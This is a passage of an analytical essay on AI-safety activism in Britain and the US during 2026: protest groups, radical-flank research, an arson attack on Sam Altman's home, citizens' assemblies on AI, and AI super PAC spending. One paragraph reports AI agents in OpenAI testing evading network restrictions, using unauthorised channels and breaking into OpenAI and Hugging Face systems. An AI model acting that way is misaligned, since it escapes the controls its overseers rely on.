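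Pull the Plug is a newer British group. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion. It wants the government to set up citizens' assemblies with binding power over AI. Its *About Us* page says it is neither against technology nor anti-AI. By October 2026 it had about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. Some of them disrupt industry events. That autumn, a small team got into a London hotel dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak and shouted until staff wrestled them out.

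These details come from *Pull the plug*, an article on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. It is a copy of a report that Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits to the Guardian. According to the report, Pull the Plug's money comes from an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. This is odd for a group that describes its founders as "ordinary people" and demands openness from technology companies.

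### A resignation fills the streets

Two events in the summer of 2026 brought the groups far more volunteers than their own campaigning had. In July, during internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents got past network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems (Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*). Volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week.

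On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27, had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and was almost unknown. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he accused the companies of moving too fast towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that his former colleagues sincerely thought the technology might kill everyone before the decade was out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that within days the heads of rival AI companies agreed it was time to slow down.

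PauseAI got 681 volunteer sign-ups that week and organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told supporters to drop everything and contact journalists and policymakers, because this was the kind of chance they had dreamed of. Signing up takes a minute, though, and the figures don't show how many of the 681 were still volunteering in December.

*Go Mobilize*, an earlier study of protests against genetically modified food, had anticipated something like this. It found that small protests could get disproportionate press coverage, and that European policy changed after a few "trigger events" shifted public opinion. It listed whether AI would have such events among its main uncertainties, and suggested that a strike by AI workers might be a trigger event.

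Both sides can cite Coxon's case. People listened to him because he had worked inside the companies, which supports Leicht's view that expert credibility is the field's best asset. He also decided on his own to leave and wasn't a prominent member of any campaign. But frightened people then looked for something to do, and because PauseAI already existed, it could offer them a protest that week.

Turnout grew too. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that the joint march of February 2026 had about 300 at its peak, though Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day. On 21 November PauseAI UK led a march from the BBC to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported nearly 1,000 people, most of them young, though Yeni Şafak says only "hundreds".

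On 5 December Pull the Plug held its own march on much the same route. A News reports that hundreds came, including people from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff who were fighting local data centres. Omni's *Hundratals demonstrerar* reported the same day that several hundred people had also gathered in Stockholm. These are respectable turnouts for such young groups, but nearly a million people marched for the nuclear freeze in New York.

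### Have Leicht's predictions come true?

Leicht was right that opponents would call the movement fake. Humans First faced that accusation within weeks of its launch. After the September protests, the conservative site Legal Insurrection published Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026). Supporters of rapid AI development called Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated plot. Hindustan Times did find that a network of AI safety non-profits, some with funders close to effective altruism, had quickly amplified him.

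His more important prediction was that officials would then dismiss public support that would have existed anyway. There is less evidence of that, since Trump's pollster took voters' anger about data centres seriously in his leaked memo. But that anger is easier to believe in than fear of superintelligence, which officials may still dismiss.

The London marches are the best test of whether neighbouring causes take over a movement. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to the joint march in February and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb". He thought the mood was generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies, and he didn't want to support that. Miller explains in *Joseph Miller's quick takes* that PauseAI UK had prepared for this by keeping its own name, sign-up page and demands, all focused on the risks of future AI, while working with Pull the Plug on the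 event.

By the end of the year, supporters of the two causes were marching separately. Protesters on 21 November talked to reporters about extinction. The appeal for the December march, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. More than 30 organisations supported that march, including Amnesty International UK and Black Lives Matter UK, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). So Leicht seems right that a broad coalition will drop the subject of extinction, but wrong that a group devoted to it must drop it too.

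The November march is also evidence against McCoy's claim that extinction was "not the message" that would bring hundreds of people to a protest. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) put the crowd at roughly 1,000 people, at least as many as most reports gave for the 30-group coalition two weeks later. However, crowd estimates are rough, and McCoy was speaking before Coxon made the subject famous.

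PauseAI has also changed tactics without changing its goal. In February it wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, which PauseAI (2026) called a first step towards binding international regulation. In November the marchers went to the prime minister's door and asked for the regulation itself. That change was easy, and a harder test of Leicht's worry about outdated demands would be PauseAI's own experts deciding that a pause was no longer useful.

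### When do radicals help moderates?

A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can help everyone by making an issue more prominent, or bring the whole movement down, particularly if people turn violent. She cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, as an example of one that helped. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with making home insulation a prominent issue, which let more moderate groups win policy changes.

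Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each experiment, participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement that was either moderate or radical. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical aims didn't have this effect. The researchers think the moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

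A British study found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and three colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group, and the United Nations was holding its climate summit that week, so news from the summit might explain part of the small rise.

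Radical groups themselves seem to lose public support when they use extreme tactics. In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people gave less support to movements whose tactics were more extreme. Fournes predicts the same for AI activism. He calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and thinks it would give AI companies "a golden opportunity" to portray the whole movement as criminal.

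So moderates can gain only if people can tell them from the radicals. Leicht knows this research and thinks AI groups won't meet that condition. Participants in the experiments read about two clearly separate groups, and most British adults had known Friends of the Earth for years. But PauseAI and StopAI have nearly the same name, and StopAI's founders came from PauseAI. PauseAI UK has marched with Pull the Plug, whose members disrupt dinners. PauseAI and PauseAI US are also separate organisations, and they have fallen out (*PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*). A voter who sees a headline about an arrested AI protester is unlikely to tell these groups apart.

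A church or union that wants AI tested before release would be much harder to confuse with StopAI than PauseAI is. If contrast with StopAI helps anyone in AI policy, it will probably help groups like those more.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier that year he had written online about death and existential risk from AI. Within two days police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to Moreno-Gama, over shots fired at the same house.

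Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both protest groups, though only through public forums. PauseAI said he had joined its chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." StopAI said he had introduced himself on its forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told firmly that it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

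Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when it doesn't call for violence. She blames Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who insist that extinction is imminent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it is wrong to blame the attack on the mere existence of protest groups. He says the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, and that ignoring today's critics could have the same result. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

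Some people seem better off organising than worrying alone. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student in Leicester, believes AI could end humanity within two years and cries about it a few times a week. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that she has paused her degree to write about AI safety, hand out leaflets and give talks, and that she helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned.

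StopAI's history is less reassuring. In November 2025 its co-founder Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of its leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff to shelter in place. StopAI says it removed him. Its rule against violence protected the group, both then and when Moreno-Gama asked about being banned, but it doesn't seem to have calmed either man. A forum that bans people for talking about violence also can no longer monitor them, so moderators need to decide in advance when to call the police.

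Transformer argues that if frightening messages reliably radicalised people, decades of warnings about climate change would have led to attacks on oil executives. That is a fair point about executives, but far-left and anarchist groups protesting over climate change and AI have claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany in the past year. People can also have motives for violence other than fear of extinction. Also in April, somebody fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home in protest at plans for a data centre, so violence could remain a risk even if campaigners stopped mentioning extinction.

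None of these cases can settle whether organising causes or prevents violence overall. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who were equally frightened and angry but differed in whether they had joined a group. They would also need far more attacks to study than have occurred.

The damage to experts that Leicht predicted is also hard to find. Many strangers on social media cheered the attack, which shows an unpleasant hostility toward AI executives but suggests the attack didn't turn them against the cause. Five months later, Anthropic's chief executive said he agreed with more of Coxon's warning than he disagreed with. The effect might have been very different if someone had died in the attack.

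### Narrow groups instead of one movement

Leicht wants the public involved in AI policy through many narrow organisations, each speaking for a constituency about the part of AI that affects it, such as workers on automation or artists on copyright. He points to Encode as a model, which combined its standing as a youth group with work on laws against sexual images of children. A group like this is less likely to drift away from its original issue, because its members joined for that issue. If it does something foolish, the public is less likely to blame AI safety researchers.

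Some of the fastest growth in 2026 came from a group of this kind, Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a 100-year-old charity best known for defending green belt land. As companies planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland, its supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000. Its supporters study cooling systems and file freedom of information requests. The charity could not plausibly be called a front for AI safety donors.

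Leicht's position is closer to McCoy's than their language suggests. McCoy also wants to start with the people AI affects most, because they will fight hardest. The two men disagree about whether to unite these groups. Leicht would let them work separately from one bill to the next, while McCoy thinks they can beat the industry's money only by combining their power.

Leicht's plan has an obvious gap because none of the groups he cites has a reason to ask for limits on superintelligence. A rural charity wants fewer data centres in the countryside, and an artists' group wants payment for copied work. A narrow group can take up catastrophic risk, as Encode did when it co-sponsored SB 1047, but Encode had to choose to go beyond the issues that first attracted its members.

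PauseAI UK could fill that gap, and in one sense it is already the kind of group Leicht recommends. It has one issue and one demand, and costs about £100,000 a year to run. In November it drew up to a thousand people, who mostly seem to have come because of that issue. Leicht would object that the public identifies the group with AI safety, so its mistakes would still hurt the experts. That is a real risk, but the policy needs some group to ask for it.

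## Can citizens help to write the policy?

Campaigns mostly ask citizens to support a policy that somebody else has written. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that citizens should also help to decide what the policy is. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar one in Cambridge. They complained that a small, unusual group of researchers defines the catastrophe, chooses the values at stake and recommends the remedies for everyone else.

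### Whose catastrophe is it?

In his early papers, Bostrom defines existential catastrophe to include both extinction and a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. By that definition, a world in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as dying out in a nuclear war.

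Cremer and Kemp trace this definition to three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable for people to become more than human. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one with the most total well-being. Strong longtermism holds that some choices should depend mainly on their effects in the far future. Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs, which is plausible, though they have little direct evidence. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and say researchers need to survey the wider public.

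These values affect which remedies people propose. Someone who regards stagnation as a catastrophe has a strong reason not to recommend stopping a technology. Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could catch anyone building a doomsday device. He thought it hardly realistic to give up the technologies instead. Other people might much prefer a ban on the technologies to wearing the tag. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in the book version of their paper, warn that remedies can be dangerous too. For example, fear of sudden nuclear war helped to give the American president sole power to launch the country's nuclear weapons.

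They give three reasons for involving the public. First, everyone has a stake in human survival, so anyone who leaves people out needs a compelling argument. Second, varied groups may make fewer mistakes. Lu Hong and Scott Page showed, in theory and in computer simulations, that a diverse group can be more accurate than a less diverse one whose members are individually better, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore used that result to argue for democracy. Third, ordinary people would restrain extreme ideas. Under techno-utopian reasoning, sacrificing a billion living people could be justified by a tiny improvement in the odds of settling the galaxy, but ordinary people would hardly agree to it.

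Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct from the question of which futures are worth having, and to state their assumptions openly. They also want the field to recruit people with different values. Most importantly, they want it to put its policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and wait for a wider group of citizens to approve them.

Their objection to the definition matters less for a campaign against extinction, which they accept nearly everyone wants to avoid. Their complaint that the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies is also out of date, because MIRI now calls for that. But MIRI chose its demand before it turned to the public, so their complaint about who decides still applies.

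### Experts, secrets and delay

Most people know little about virology or machine learning, and critics doubt that involving them would improve decisions. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that non-experts share experts' biases and tend to play down rare catastrophes, which they have never experienced. Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens are more often accused of being too cautious, about nuclear power and genetically modified food. People may well ignore a danger that nobody has mentioned to them and overreact to one in the news. The result about diverse groups also doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. Defenders of expert rule point to independent central banks, which seem to get better results than elected politicians.

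However, experts and citizens could divide the work. Physicists can estimate how likely an experiment is to go wrong, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk everyone else should accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* made this point two decades before Cremer and Kemp, objecting that the scientists whom laboratories chose to consult were using their personal standards to decide how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable.

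Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, wants AI policy to be democratic but opposes wider direct participation. He argues that it duplicates existing institutions and takes so many resources that it leads to injustice. He would rather make the administrators and executives who already take decisions more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, call eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions, but allow that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Himmelreich's objection about resources seems strong for the thousands of small decisions that go into an AI product, but it is much weaker for a single decision on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

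Deliberation also takes time. Siddarth's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* describes a trade-off in which cautious technocrats give up participation for safety, while supporters of participation give up progress. People who want AI to slow down won't mind losing some progress. They have more reason to fear that a government would do nothing during a two-year consultation.

A citizens' panel on engineered pandemics couldn't safely read everything that the experts know. One commenter on Cremer's forum post about the paper, also called *Democratising Risk*, gave ways of making bioweapons that could kill everyone as an example of knowledge nobody should spread. But citizens wouldn't need to see a dangerous sequence to decide whether companies must check who is ordering DNA. Cremer thinks the field classifies too much information as hazardous. Outsiders also can't check claims that are kept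 secret. Another commenter complained that the paper ignored future generations. They can't take part in any democracy, though they didn't choose today's experts either.

Critics of popular decision-making can also point to the mixed record of referendums. In 2018 about two-thirds of Irish voters chose to repeal a constitutional ban on abortion, after a citizens' assembly had recommended changing the law. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care, subjects that another assembly had studied. Almost none of the voters in either year had taken part in the assemblies' weekends of study, so the results are better evidence about referendums than about assemblies.

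### How a panel works

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot spend time studying an issue and then make recommendations. Organizers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample of people, let them study and discuss the issue, then survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026).

Drawing members by lot is meant to correct for self-selection, because open meetings attract people with strong opinions and free time. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how hard that is. The centre, part of a Swiss technical university, wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to give up four days. These volunteers were more likely to have a degree than respondents as a whole (49% against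 44%) and less likely to be on the right (7% against 11%). The organisers weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to offset such differences, then drew 40 names. In the final group, 37.5% had a degree and 8% were on the right.

Weighting can correct only for traits the organisers asked about. The 177 volunteers were 2.5% of the people invited, and they may have trusted universities more than those who didn't volunteer. Most of the 40 also came from households with enough money, which gives some support to Himmelreich's worry about injustice.

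The briefing is meant to correct for ignorance and one-sided news. Few people have much reason to study a policy when they have one vote among millions, but panel members have more reason because each is one of a few dozen or a few hundred. In Fishkin's polls, a committee of people who disagree checks that the materials are accurate and give both sides.

Organisers randomly assign participants to small groups, which bring together people who would rarely meet. A moderator draws out the arguments on each side without revealing her own view. Each group then agrees on questions for experts who disagree with one another. Without such rules, discussion can make like-minded people's views more extreme.

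A deliberative poll ends with a confidential questionnaire, so nobody has to go along with the group. Assemblies usually vote on a list of recommendations. Ministers can use such a list more easily than a poll's table of averages, but assembly members may feel more pressure to agree.

### Does deliberation change minds?

The best evidence comes from an experiment called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. A comparison group of 844 answered the same questions without taking part, and its views hardly changed.

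On 26 of the proposals, most Democrats and most Republicans began on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at its own end of the scale. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. The average ratings show that they converged in different ways.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
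|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 2.9 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Both parties became more welcoming to refugees, and the gap between them shrank because Republicans moved more than twice as far. On vehicles, Democrats did nearly all the moving. The gap didn't shrink on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy. Reading alone probably wouldn't have had these effects. When researchers tested the parts of earlier deliberative polls separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

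Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back to their original views, and the remaining effects on policy views seemed to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group. They argue that a panel is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is fair if the panel is advising a government, but campaigners shouldn't expect a weekend of discussion to create lasting supporters.

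Voting intentions did differ a year later, when participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points and the comparison group favoured him by four. The researchers think the weekend made people more politically engaged. Participants were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the comparison group from the start, but the researchers still found a difference after adjusting for such characteristics, mainly among people with moderate views. This is one experiment, led by the method's inventor, so it would be good to see sceptics repeat it.

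*DeliberationBench* notes that deliberation can reduce party division when the issue is a complex policy question rather than mainly a symbol of identity. Much of AI policy still seems to be complex rather than symbolic. If so, a panel on AI would be more likely to reduce division now than after the parties have fought several elections over it.

### What panels have recommended

The 40 Swiss citizens met in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals, which they summarized as "AI, good servant, bad master." They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a label for work made by people, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions by itself.

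None of the 20 proposals mentions extinction or superintelligence, yet in a survey the organisers ran beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members may have cared more about jobs and schools, or they may have heard little about larger risks. The centre's Marcel Salathé gave the opening lecture, which covered AI's history, workings and resources, as well as open models. A different lecturer might have led the panel to different proposals. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they left with a more favourable view of AI.

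The centre's report offers the proposals as a basis for political debate and mentions no government promise to respond to them. Ireland, which has more experience with assemblies than almost any other country, has been slow to hold one on AI. A parliamentary committee recommended one in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations reported in Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and repeated the call six months later. At that point its vice-chair, who belongs to a governing party, was still urging the government to act, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, a meeting of stakeholders, rather than citizens picked by lot, recommended a permanent assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

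In 2017 South Korea's government asked a panel of citizens whether to finish two nuclear reactors, and said beforehand that it would respect their answer. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that, among members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days together. The president had campaigned against the reactors, but his government resumed construction.

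### Asking a billion users at once

Landemore, whose work Cremer and Kemp relied on, would prefer assemblies in as many countries as possible, ending in a global one, but she fears there isn't time. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay for the magazine Noema, she proposed starting with the chatbots people already use. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users. The companies could ask all their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it.

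Her plan has three tiers:

- AI models would collect and combine the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months, showing where regions disagree.
- People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderators, and correct it.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

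The result would have no legal force. Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. If AI advanced too fast for the later tiers, the world would at least have the first draft.

Companies have already tried parts of this. In 2022 Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and it later ran two smaller forums on AI. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit partner gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model proved less biased in some respects than the standard one. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes such experiments as promising. But Landemore points out that a small internal team, with a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. She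 also advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that paid ten teams to design ways of consulting the public, and says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

She admits that the first tier has serious problems. Users aren't representative of humanity, and AI models may distort what users tell them. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any of those countries. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on those constitutions and corrected this.

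The first tier also leaves out nearly every step that makes a panel useful, so it would be a very large opinion poll with some of the weaknesses of polls that campaigners pay for. Participants would not be chosen by lot, so it would miss people who avoid chatbots, and American non-users are more negative about AI than heavy users. No committee of opponents would check the questions, and participants would not have to listen to each other. The companies would also be running a consultation on how to govern themselves.

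The second tier restores conversation, and some evidence suggests that AI can moderate it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews a 2023 study in which participants rated AI-moderated discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones. Participants also reported learning about people unlike themselves and said that their groups had considered opposing arguments. The evidence is limited, according to the review. Participants' satisfaction also doesn't show that online groups change minds or reduce party division as much as in-person meetings do.

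An hour of discussion on a screen seems likely to change attitudes less than a long weekend together. In Dallas, members kept the same small group all weekend and got to know one another. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford University (2021) that participants "began to see one another as human beings", and that attitudes shifted as they learned how a policy would affect others in the room. An organiser might be expected to say so, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of meeting in person from that of talking for four days.

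AI agents can't yet replace the citizens. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built agents from the records of real South Korean respondents and had them debate the reactors in 83 groups of six. The agents' starting views differed from the real panel's, and so did the way their views changed. Among agents that took a side, between 29% and 89% initially favoured finishing the reactors, depending on the setup, compared with 57% in the real panel.

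### Who would make a government listen?

Citizens' panels disband when their work ends, and ministers lose no votes by ignoring them. Climate assemblies have recommended laws against ecocide (the mass destruction of nature) and sweeping changes across the economy. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

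Few people had organised around the idea of a citizens' panel on AI before 2026. A British petition for an urgent citizens' assembly with binding recommendations had 85 signatures when it closed in September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Pull the Plug has since taken up much the same demand and can bring hundreds of people to a march.

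Unions, churches and campaign groups could give a panel the supporters it lacks by agreeing beforehand to campaign for whatever it recommends. They would risk having to campaign for something they dislike. PauseAI, for example, wants a pause, but a panel like the Swiss one might end up liking AI more and ask for labels and retraining instead. A group that can't take that risk could still promise to demand that the government respond publicly to every recommendation and explain each rejection.

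## Has public pressure changed policy?

A campaign can fairly claim to have changed policy if a law or an official's position changed, the change followed the pressure, and there is some reason to think it wouldn't have happened anyway. The first two conditions are easy to check, but the third is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pressure. An official who signs a bill after a march, for example, may have already planned to sign it.

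Leading the Future, the AI industry's network of super PACs, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida in November 2026. Donalds still came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He risked alienating a generous backer, so his stand is better evidence of pressure than a speech that carried no such risk. But Ron DeSantis, the governor he will replace, had already been pushing for state rules, and Donalds may have been following other Florida Republicans.

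### Who paid for the AI election

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million of spending by AI super PACs in federal filings up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from the pro-industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. NDTV Profit gives higher totals of at least $54 million for the pro-industry Leading the Future and more than $63 million for its main rival, Public First, probably because these include state races such as Donalds's. On either count, the side that wanted regulation spent more, which few people expected in April, when Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger".

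Leading the Future's biggest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees objected.

Anthropic, an AI company, was the best-known backer of the other side. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit linked to the Public First super PACs, on condition that none of it went towards electing anyone. Anthropic (2026) announced the second half in July. The gift can still free up money for elections. As Transformer explains, a non-profit of this kind generally has to keep political work below half of its spending, so a large gift for public education lets it spend more of other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his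 own to the Public First super PAC, which was free to spend it on campaigns (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)). Anthropic may be both Baptist and bootlegger, sincerely wanting the rules and also expecting to cope with them better than its rivals.

Public First's money isn't a good measure of public pressure either. In Illinois's March primaries, both networks opposed progressives who wanted fairly heavy regulation, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026).

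The two networks spent about $23 million on a single Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Public First supported him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35% (UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*).

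The industry can't claim much from that, because the $23 million at most changed which supporter of AI regulation went to Congress. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres. He had also been the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

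### Results by party

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, 41 of whom won, while Public First backed 17, 10 of whom won. These results make the AI industry look far more successful than it was, because Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs do the same. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the largest crypto super PAC won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

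In the races that Gage names, a candidate's party was a much better guide to the result than which AI network had backed him.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (stricter rules) | Won: Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer. Won: Ricketts |
| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | Won: Moskowitz | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout |

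The most surprising defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Anger at data centres may well have helped Andrews, but Democrats also won Senate races that night in Texas and Kansas.

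The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, spent about $1 million supporting Mike Rogers, whom it had praised for wanting AI to slow down, but he lost in Michigan. It also backed losing Republicans in Maine, Iowa and Kansas. The group may not be much of an ally to safety campaigners, however. Gage counts it as pro-industry, and in Kansas it bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

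Most voters had little chance to judge any of these candidates on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes generic advertisements, including one for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican supported by Public First, that quoted Trump as saying she "will never let you down".

### Did two groups defeat 11 candidates?

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation, according to AP (2026). All six opponents it targeted lost. Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, targeted five candidates in the general election, and all five lost. Gage reports the combined record as "11 for 11" but warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

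The 11 targets included only ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran (The Straits Times' *US midterms*).

The record is more impressive the less likely the ten were to lose without the groups' money. If each had the same chance of losing and the results were independent, the probability that all ten would lose is that chance raised to the tenth power.

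| Hypothetical chance that each would lose anyway | Chance that all ten would lose |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

(Counting Husted twice, as "11 for 11" does, would turn the 35% into 31%.)

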